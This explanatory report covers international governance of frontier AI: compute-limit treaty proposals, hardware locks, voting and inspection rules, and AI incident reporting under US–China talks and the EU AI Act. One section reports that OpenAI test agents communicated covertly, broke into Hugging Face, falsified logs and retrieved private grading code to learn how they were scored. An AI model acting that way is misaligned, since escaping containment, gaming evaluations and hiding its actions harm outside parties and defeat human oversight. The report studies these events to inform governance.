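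American tactics depended on how much the United States could achieve by opting out. Rejecting the health amendments gave the administration what it wanted, so it had little reason to punish countries that accepted them. The shipping and tax rules would have applied to American companies even if the United States rejected them. That made the rules harder to escape, but it also gave the United States a strong reason to pressure other governments to oppose them. All three disputes involved the same administration, and another might have accepted the shipping charge or the tax, as the previous one was prepared to do.

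The threats worked because both arrangements still needed other governments to act. The shipping charge needed a two-thirds vote before states' silence could count as acceptance. The backstop depended on each country keeping the tax in its own law, and any government that did so risked American surcharges on its investors.

Measures that governments apply on their own territory have held up better. The domestic top-up tax, the first of the three steps, still covers American subsidiaries, provided the country treats all multinationals alike. Ireland's finance bill of November 2026 exempts US-based groups from the other two steps but keeps the Irish top-up on their profits in Ireland, according to Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026). In the earlier example, the low-tax country could still collect the full $10 million, but if it chose not to, no other country could use the minimum tax to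 collect it. In shipping, the EU and Britain still apply their own emissions rules to ships that use their ports.

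## 2023–2026: Limits on AI compute and how they could bind the United States and China

No treaty limits compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The health amendments could go ahead without the United States, but a limit on compute would achieve little if either the United States or China refused it, because most leading AI developers are in those two countries.

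Neither the United States nor China is close to accepting a limit on AI compute. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that leaders of more than 20 countries, not including the United States or China, had just called for binding safety measures. The same day, António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then told the Security Council that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

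Trump also objects to cooperating with China. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot". Xi Jinping said in July that no single country should dominate AI and called for cooperation, but China has not agreed to slow down or offered to cap its own training.

### The carve-outs in the Council of Europe convention

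One binding treaty on AI already exists, but it leaves out most of what a compute limit would cover. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it, but China took no part in the negotiations.

The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It does not apply to national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also mostly exempts research and development on unreleased systems, unless testing them could interfere with rights. Each government can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The United States had pushed for this flexibility during the talks.

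Every member can use these exemptions, but they most benefit states with large AI companies and armed forces. Nearly all training of leading models is private research on unreleased systems, so it falls under two of the exemptions. The convention also has no penalties. Governments report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss the reports and help settle disputes.

### Counting chips

Researchers have proposed caps on training compute since 2023, mainly because outsiders can measure it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a better training method that can be sent in an email. The chips also come from very few suppliers. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced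 ones.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore limit the number of operations:

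| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft also requires every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take around a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, a cluster of this size, the largest allowed outside declared facilities, would take almost two years to reach the ban's threshold.

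Such a cap weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the 10²⁴ ban in a little over four years. Their draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Because ideas can't be counted, the draft relies on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers to enforce that part.

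In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. California's 2025 law on large AI developers uses 10²⁶ as its threshold. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and says that the higher one left an incident at the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

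OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a different measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would use it to compare models and build shared safety standards. Kaplan's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), points out that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but was less capable overall, according to IT之家, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

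Perplexity is also harder to verify than compute, which is a weakness in a treaty. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but measuring perplexity requires access to the model and an agreed test that the developer has not trained for. Compute is a poor measure of danger, and a fixed threshold will get worse every year, but rival states could check compute more easily than the alternatives. Any treaty based on compute would need a quick way to lower the threshold, so the voting rule for changing it matters as much as the voting rule for penalties.

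### A treaty with two vetoes

The MIRI draft gives that power to the United States and China. They are the first members of its Executive Council, which they may later enlarge. The council decides everything by consensus, and each member can also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day.

The draft makes one exception for urgent changes. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately lower the compute threshold, reduce the size of unmonitored clusters or extend the research ban. The change lapses after 30 days unless every council member accepts it. Neither the United States nor China can block it during those 30 days, but either can end it afterwards by not accepting it. This lets the technical body respond to a surprise without giving it lasting power over either state.

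Other countries get much less. Any training run of more than 10²² operations, anywhere, needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The two powers can amend the treaty for everyone by agreeing between themselves. Other members may comment and attend review conferences but cannot vote.

The same consensus rule protects the United States and China from penalties, because the council decides whether a member has broken the agreement and each of them can block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues rely instead on "protective actions", which any member may take as a last resort if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These can go as far as cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. The council reviews each action but can condemn it only by consensus. Under this reversed consensus, a strike by the United States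 or China would stand unless the attacker itself joined in condemning it.

This arrangement could work against a small country. Striking a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous, so the main restraint on each nuclear power would be the fear that the other would resume its own AI development. That may be enough if both states believe AI development is dangerous, much as mutual restraint kept the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in force despite the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk.

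A separate version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats states more equally. Under its Article XIV, a majority of the Executive Council can change technical definitions. The council can also recommend amendments to all members, and these pass if no state rejects them within 90 days. Any country could still block such an amendment, but it would have to object in its own name before the deadline, so the rule would mainly prevent delay by slow or indifferent states.

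### Named approvers or a supermajority

Building controls into AI hardware could make a limit on compute harder to ignore. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study a proposed security processor that would sit beside each AI chip and either prove what the chip had done or block forbidden work. For example, it could block the training of a model above a certain size until the model had passed safety checks.

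The processor would accept new rules only with the right digital signatures. Aarne and Petrie compare two ways to decide whose signatures count. Under the first, every member of a short list of major states or blocs would have to sign, and smaller countries could share a place on the list. Under the second, new rules would need only a set majority of the votes, and no state would necessarily have a veto.

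Major states would probably insist on enough votes to block new rules alone, because the others could otherwise pass a rule against a type of chip or model that one country mainly uses. Once every major state has that many votes, the supermajority requirement works much like a list of states that must each approve.

That veto lets the state least worried about AI set the pace for all of them. Aarne and Petrie would reduce this problem by giving every set of rules an expiry date, perhaps three months away. After that date, a chip without an update locks or falls back to a basic set of permitted uses, so a state can't keep an old rule forever by blocking a new one.

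But expiry lets any approver threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority, or even a single approver, extend the current rules. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If a majority has to sign, two states out of three could extract concessions from the third by threatening to withhold their signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest technical remedies, such as signing devices that cannot approve two conflicting versions, but say these need more research.

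Aarne and Petrie are also cautious about locks in general, and think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the underlying risks. Under such an agreement, chips would only report what they do, so a state that caught a rival cheating could immediately drop the limits itself. With locked chips, a state that had secretly learned to break the locks could race ahead while the others were still working out how to unlock their own.

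### When the limit ends

A government will be more willing to accept a limit if it knows when the limit can end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found none that set specific conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their terms for ending mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

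Finke considers several tests for relaxing a compute limit. Experts could certify progress in AI safety, but governments might not accept their judgment. A long period without AI incidents is easier to check, but it provides little information about models that the treaty has kept anyone from building, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an incident. Finke recommends choosing the test later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

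Under this design, the limit continues only if the parties vote to keep it, so a powerful state could escape it by waiting five years and withholding its agreement. The MIRI draft has no end date, and the two powers must agree before anyone relaxes the limit. An expiry date weakens a restriction, although it makes an exemption less harmful. Finke's version is still easier to sign, because governments may accept a temporary limit when they would refuse a permanent one.

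The proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. Signatories could then respond if an outsider started to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. The MIRI draft would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to remove its large chip clusters from its territory or disable them. It is hard to imagine a great power doing this after deciding to leave, so Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including switches that would let each power shut down the other's data centres.

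### Inspections that go ahead unless states stop them

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including that of a great power. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accused nor the accuser takes part in that vote.

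Three-quarters of the 41 members is 31, so the accused would have to find, overnight, 31 other governments willing to protect it. The accused cannot refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate over what the inspectors see and may take up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them in.

The United States and China both joined on these terms. But in 1998 Congress passed an implementing law that lets the president deny any inspection in the United States that may threaten national security. A refusal would still break the convention, since the exemption exists only in American law. Any response would be up to the other members.

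No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, though the convention has been in force for more than 25 years. The United States has repeatedly accused Russia of breaking the convention but has not used the procedure. A country that requests an inspection has to reveal some of what it knows, could prompt a request to inspect its own sites, and may clear its rival's name if the inspectors find nothing.

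Under the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours of the request. China had wanted a two-thirds majority, and 30 was a compromise between that and a simple majority. Once the inspectors have submitted a progress report, however, the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to stop it. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

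Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, but they replaced its voting rule with one even more protective than the test ban's:

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 41 states | 51 states | United States and China at first |
| Votes | 31 to stop an inspection | 30 to start one | Both to start one |
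| Deadline for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours | None given |
| If the council is divided | Inspectors go | Inspectors stay at home | Inspectors stay at home |
| What the accused needs to escape | 31 other states | 22 members that do not vote in favour | Its own veto, if it is on the council |

The draft also requires the inspected state to approve the inspectors. It partly makes up for this by providing for routine monitoring, which does not depend on an accusation, and by letting the two powers run their own intelligence operations. But if American intelligence found a hidden Chinese data centre, China could still block an inspection of it. The older chemical weapons rule, which both states have already accepted, would work better here.

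### What middle powers could do together

Smaller states in the chip supply chain have disproportionate influence over AI. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms supply essential chemicals and equipment. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggest that governments could keep it that way.

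These countries could agree to supply chips and equipment only to buyers who accept inspections. They could start without American or Chinese consent. Their rule would apply on their own territory, like the port charges and domestic taxes that have survived American pressure better than global schemes have. The leaders who called for binding measures in September might provide political support.

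Most of the states with leverage over chips depend on the United States for their defence, Taiwan most of all. Taiwan is also outside the UN, but Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspections by separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear sites. However, its government would be very unlikely to withhold chips from the country it counts on to deter a Chinese invasion. Middle powers could probably impose conditions on one another and on most other countries. They could withhold chips from the United States only if they acted together, and even then at great risk.

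### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It combines the strongest procedures from other fields to find out where a powerful state could still escape the rules. Suppose a compute treaty has a council of 21 states, including the United States and China, with one vote each.

1. **Finding.** A panel of independent experts decides whether a state has exceeded the limit or refused an inspection. A refusal counts as a breach, so the panel does not need to get into the building. Panel members serve one long term and stay until someone replaces them. A nominee takes a vacant seat unless two-thirds of the council objects.
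2. **Penalty.** The treaty fixes the penalty in advance. The state receives no new advanced chips, and its large clusters lose their licences.
3. **Vote.** The council has 30 days to stop the penalty. The accused cannot vote, and 14 of the other 20 members must vote against the penalty to stop it.
4. **Licences.** Each large cluster needs a new digital licence every 30 days. Five governments hold signing keys, and three must sign. The accused's own signature does not count. Without a licence, chips can still run existing approved models, so that hospitals and businesses keep their services.

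If acting against the accused required a two-thirds vote, it would escape if seven of the other 20 members withheld support. Under this rule, the accused needs 14 of them to defend it publicly. If fewer do, its last licences expire within 60 days of the finding. A shorter period would be safer, because a developer could finish some training runs in 60 days, but it would leave less time to correct a mistake.

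The design avoids the flaws that disabled the WTO's appeals court and the Iran sanctions committee, since a single objector cannot leave the panel empty. Its weak point is the licences. They lapse unless governments act, so key holders could shut down an innocent state's chips simply by refusing to sign. To prevent this, the treaty could require fewer signatures, but then the accused would need fewer friends to keep its chips running in defiance of the council:

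| Signatures needed out of five | Refusals that would shut down an innocent state | Key holders that could rescue an accused one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

The last column assumes that the accused holds one of the five keys. No setting protects against both abuses, so who holds the keys matters more than the vote in the council. If the holders were the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, three American allies could protect the United States or shut down China. China would insist on other holders, and the United States would object to most of the countries China preferred.

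The locks would also take time to matter, because chips already in use do not have them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, about 60% of all AI computing power would be under licence after one year and 84% after two, ignoring chips that wear out. But Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips is what matters, and the old ones would still be enough to train dangerous models.

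#### If the United States refuses

Suppose the panel asks to inspect an American data centre and the president refuses, as the 1998 law lets presidents do for chemical sites. The panel can record a breach that day. But its members, knowing that the penalty is likely to stand, would face the kind of pressure that has made the European Commission reluctant to propose fines. The United States could also stop paying its share of the panel's budget, which no voting rule can prevent.

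The United States would probably fail to get 14 votes in the council, because China and its partners would vote to keep the penalty or abstain, and abstentions count against the accused. But it would not need to win this vote. It could threaten the three allied key holders with tariffs, sanctions or the loss of military protection, as it threatened governments over the shipping charge. If all three kept signing, American data centres would keep running.

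The United States could also remove the locks, since American companies design most of the chips and most of the data centres in question would be on American soil. The ban on new chips would then be the only effective part of the penalty, and it would require Taiwan to stop deliveries to the United States, its protector. A cutoff would hurt the United States badly, but it would also deprive TSMC of its largest customers. Most likely, the penalty would remain formally in force but few governments would carry it out.

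#### If China refuses

A finding against China would depend heavily on foreign intelligence, much of it American. China would say the evidence was biased, and the panel would need members whom other countries regarded as neutral. But if China openly refused an inspection, the panel could find against it on that basis alone.

China would have little chance of getting 14 votes, and the suppliers would be more willing to act against it. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan have joined it in restricting chipmaking equipment. Because of these restrictions, the penalty would take less from China than from a country that could still buy freely. China also makes its own AI chips, which foreign key holders could control only if China had agreed to install the locks, and it would have strong reason to remove them after a breach.

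Governments that applied the penalty would still have to expect damaging retaliation from China, which refines most of the world's rare earths. China's export restrictions in 2025 disrupted car factories in several countries.

| | United States refuses | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding | A panel that depends partly on American money | A panel that depends partly on American intelligence |
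| Chance of 14 votes to stop the penalty | Low | Low |
| Who carries out the penalty | Mostly American allies | Mostly American allies |
| What the accused loses | Its main supply of new chips, if Taiwan complies | Less, because it already faces export controls and makes its own chips |
| Likely retaliation | Tariffs, sanctions, weaker defence guarantees | Limits on rare earths and market access |

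The reversed vote works in both cases, but enforcement against the United States would probably fail. Enforcement against China would look much like the existing export controls, with a treaty to justify them. China has good reason to reject a system that would work mainly against it, so a version it could accept would have to give it some power over American data centres. Mutual shutdown switches would do this without relying on frightened allies, but each country would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in a crisis.

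### Would either power sign?

The obvious objection is that neither the United States nor China would agree to be bound. The United States rejects global rules on AI in principle and is very unlikely to let foreigners decide whether its data centres may run. Aarne and Petrie accept much of this when they assume major states will demand blocking power. An agreement the two powers refuse to join could also be worse than a weaker one they accept.

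Supporters can point out that powerful states have given up vetoes before. The United States did so in trade, and Russia and China did so for the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, but neither case put the signatories' own most valuable technology at risk. The chemical weapons treaty is a better precedent because the United States and China both agreed to admit inspectors to their own territory. However, the American exemption weakens that precedent, and nobody has tested the rule.

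Fear might change their calculations. Aarne and Petrie model two powers that can either keep to an agreement or race. Let the present balance of power be worth 1 to each of them, winning the race *w*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe nothing. If a state that defects wins with probability *p*, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*, then in a simplified version of their model racing is worth

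(1 − *c*) × *p* × *w*.

With *w* at 1.5 and *p* at 75%, racing is the worse choice once *c* exceeds about 11%. This is close to Aarne and Petrie's result that a perceived risk of around 10% could be enough to hold both sides to an agreement.

The model also explains why there is no agreement now. Trump says the United States is far ahead, which puts *p* close to 1, and compares warnings about AI to hoaxes, which puts *c* close to 0. Racing is then worth almost 1.5, so a government with those beliefs has no reason to sign an agreement, whatever the voting rule. If a disaster or a change of government raised *c* to 40%, even a state certain to win the race would do better under an agreement.

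A less demanding option is for the United States and China to keep their vetoes over new limits and penalties but accept the chemical weapons rule for inspections, without a national law that lets either leader refuse. Neither could then be punished against its will, but a refusal to admit inspectors would be public within days, and the other power could respond by suspending its own limits. This would not bind a state determined to race, but it would make racing in secret harder, and the danger of a secret race is what makes each power reluctant to stop first.

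## 2024–2026: Reporting AI incidents when the state concerned would rather stay silent

Unreported AI accidents are harder for inspectors to detect than AI chips, which they can count. A state that stays silent about an accident breaks its duty to report, but it usually holds most of the evidence that the accident happened. If an AI agent escapes from a test environment, the developer's staff find out first. Their own government may learn of it later, and other governments may never find out.

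Governments have understandable reasons to hide an AI incident. Disclosure may embarrass a leading company, reveal what its models can do or show attackers a weakness. It can also bring punishment from abroad. After South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days.

The hardest part of enforcing a reporting rule is finding out that an incident has happened, because a council cannot vote on an incident it has not heard about. When a state breaks a limit, the hardest part is usually the penalty, which other governments have to carry out.

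### The US–China channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but have not published what they would report or how quickly. Xi Jinping and President Biden first discussed the idea in California in 2023, and their officials met in Switzerland in May 2024. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the delegations were badly matched because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, the two presidents did agree that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

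The Trump administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed the US and Chinese governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In May Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade talks.

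Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced the channel. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers it in one sentence. The American version is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that its wording is nearly the same, except that it calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

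Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. An article on the security policy site War on the Rocks points out that the arrangement cannot be verified or enforced, and compares it to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States used that hotline to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

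A hotline is useful when a government wants to use it. *China US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, quotes a scholar who warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A government that feared this would have a strong reason to call, but much less reason to report an accident that the other side had not noticed.

Even a government willing to report AI incidents can report only those it knows about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides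 to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would exclude many escapes that did no damage, although such near misses may be the best warning of a later disaster.

China is closer to having a domestic system for reporting AI incidents. Since November 2025, it has required most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. But those rules cover network breaches, and an AI system can behave dangerously without causing one.

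The two governments made little visible progress in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes a general call from Xi to guard against AI risks but does not mention the channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

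Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of its second round. Neither government appears to have published any results by early December. Running the dialogue through the trade talks brings in senior officials but also exposes it to trade disputes. Washington had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology only days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China was threatening countermeasures.

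### The EU's duty on developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. The duty also applies to American and Chinese developers if they sell their models in the EU, so the EU does not depend on their governments to disclose incidents.

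The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. It requires a report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives exact deadlines:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
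|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days |

The time limit for the first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

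Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ministers vote on budget fines but not on these, so no state can block one in the Council. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

The EU AI Act leaves out some of the incidents that other governments would most want to hear about. It does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, which are often a developer's most capable, although tests in real-world conditions can still fall under the law.

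The United States has also shown that it will retaliate when the EU penalises American technology companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million. American officials then threatened restrictions on European companies, including SAP and the French AI developer Mistral. They also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the country. The Commission has to expect a similar reaction if it fines an American AI company, although these disputes did not concern AI incidents.

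So far the Commission has continued its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as early as that month.

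If only the companies that disclose incidents face investigation, others will learn to hide theirs. In DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, the Chinese AI expert Gong Ke recommends civil aviation as a model, including its mandatory incident reports. Under international aviation rules, accident investigators look for causes and do not assign blame. The EU could move closer to this model by fining companies much more for hiding an incident than for having one, but it would still need a way to discover hidden incidents.

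### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on a message board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. VOA adds that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

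The attack crossed from one company's computers to another's, and involved a platform that developers use all over the world. The duties to tell anyone about it were surprisingly thin:

| Who would report | To whom | Deadline | Did the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Office | 5 days under the code | Disputed |
| OpenAI | California's emergency office | 15 days | Apparently not |
| Hugging Face | An EU data protection authority | 72 hours | Only if personal data were at risk |
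| US government | Other governments | None | No such duty existed |

It is uncertain whether EU law required OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI could argue that the agents were part of research and testing, which the Act excludes, and some lawyers agree. The Commission could reply that an attack on an outside company is no longer an internal test. It is also debatable whether the break-in caused the kind of harm that the Act's definition requires, even though the code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The timing also helps OpenAI, because the duty to report had applied since August 2025 but the Commission could not fine anyone until the month after the attack.

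California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the law's compute threshold apparently excluded the break-in, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has complained.

No treaty required Washington to tell France, China or anyone else. The US–China channel did not exist yet, and even now it would leave out every other country. Australia, for example, later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals, and a private channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped it.

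The break-in left traces on computers that OpenAI did not own, so Hugging Face could have reported it even if OpenAI had said nothing. Another event that month left no traces outside OpenAI, and outsiders know of it only because OpenAI disclosed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July and retrieved private grading code.

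### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

Governments faced the same problem in 1986. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km away. Swedish experts traced the radioactive material to the Soviet Union, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

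The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed on 26 September, five months after the explosion. It requires a state to give notice "forthwith" of an accident that has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state must tell the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency the time, exact place and nature of the accident. The duty covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of nuclear material.

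The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents lets states decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, because Article 3 says only that they "may" do so. The five recognised nuclear powers separately promised that year to report such accidents voluntarily. The exemption for weapons probably secured their agreement to the convention, and within months of Chernobyl they had accepted a duty to report accidents at civilian plants. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report. The United States, China and the Soviet Union also opted out of its dispute-settlement procedures, so no other member could take them to court for breaking it.

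A Russian case shows how little happens when a state does not report. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. The amounts were too small to endanger anyone outside Russia, but scientists traced the likely source to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia's state nuclear company denied that there had been an accident, and the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident gave nobody the power to overrule the denial.

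In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site near the village of Nyonoksa killed five nuclear specialists. American officials linked it to a nuclear-powered missile. Within two days, two Russian radiation stations in the network that monitors the nuclear test ban stopped sending data. Russia said that sharing the data was voluntary. It also had no clear duty to report the explosion, because the accident involved a weapon and no dangerous release had crossed the border.

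A similar exemption for AI would be much wider. A warhead is easy to tell apart from a power station, but armed forces and businesses use many of the same AI models, so a government could call almost any embarrassing incident a military one.

### Disease reports and Wuhan

The International Health Regulations address silence more directly. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China had concealed the SARS epidemic for months in 2002 and 2003. Health officials must now assess whether an outbreak has a serious impact, is unusual or unexpected, could spread abroad, or could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

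Article 9 lets WHO use reports from other sources, such as the press, doctors or another government, without waiting for that notice. WHO must then ask the state concerned to verify the report, and the state has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information it has. If the state refuses WHO's offer to collaborate on the outbreak, WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the danger justifies it. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments but is still bound by the duty to reply.

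The first test involving a powerful state and a new global threat came in Wuhan. On 30 December 2019, urgent notices from the city's health commission about a pneumonia of unknown cause leaked online. The commission published a statement on its website the next day, and WHO found it and also saw outside reports about the pneumonia. On 1 January WHO asked China for verification. China replied on 3 January, a day late, and reported 44 cases. WHO told the public about the outbreak on social media on 4 January and gave governments more detail the next day.

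The procedure worked to the extent that the rest of the world knew about the outbreak within a week of the leak, even though China had not sent a formal notice when WHO started asking questions.

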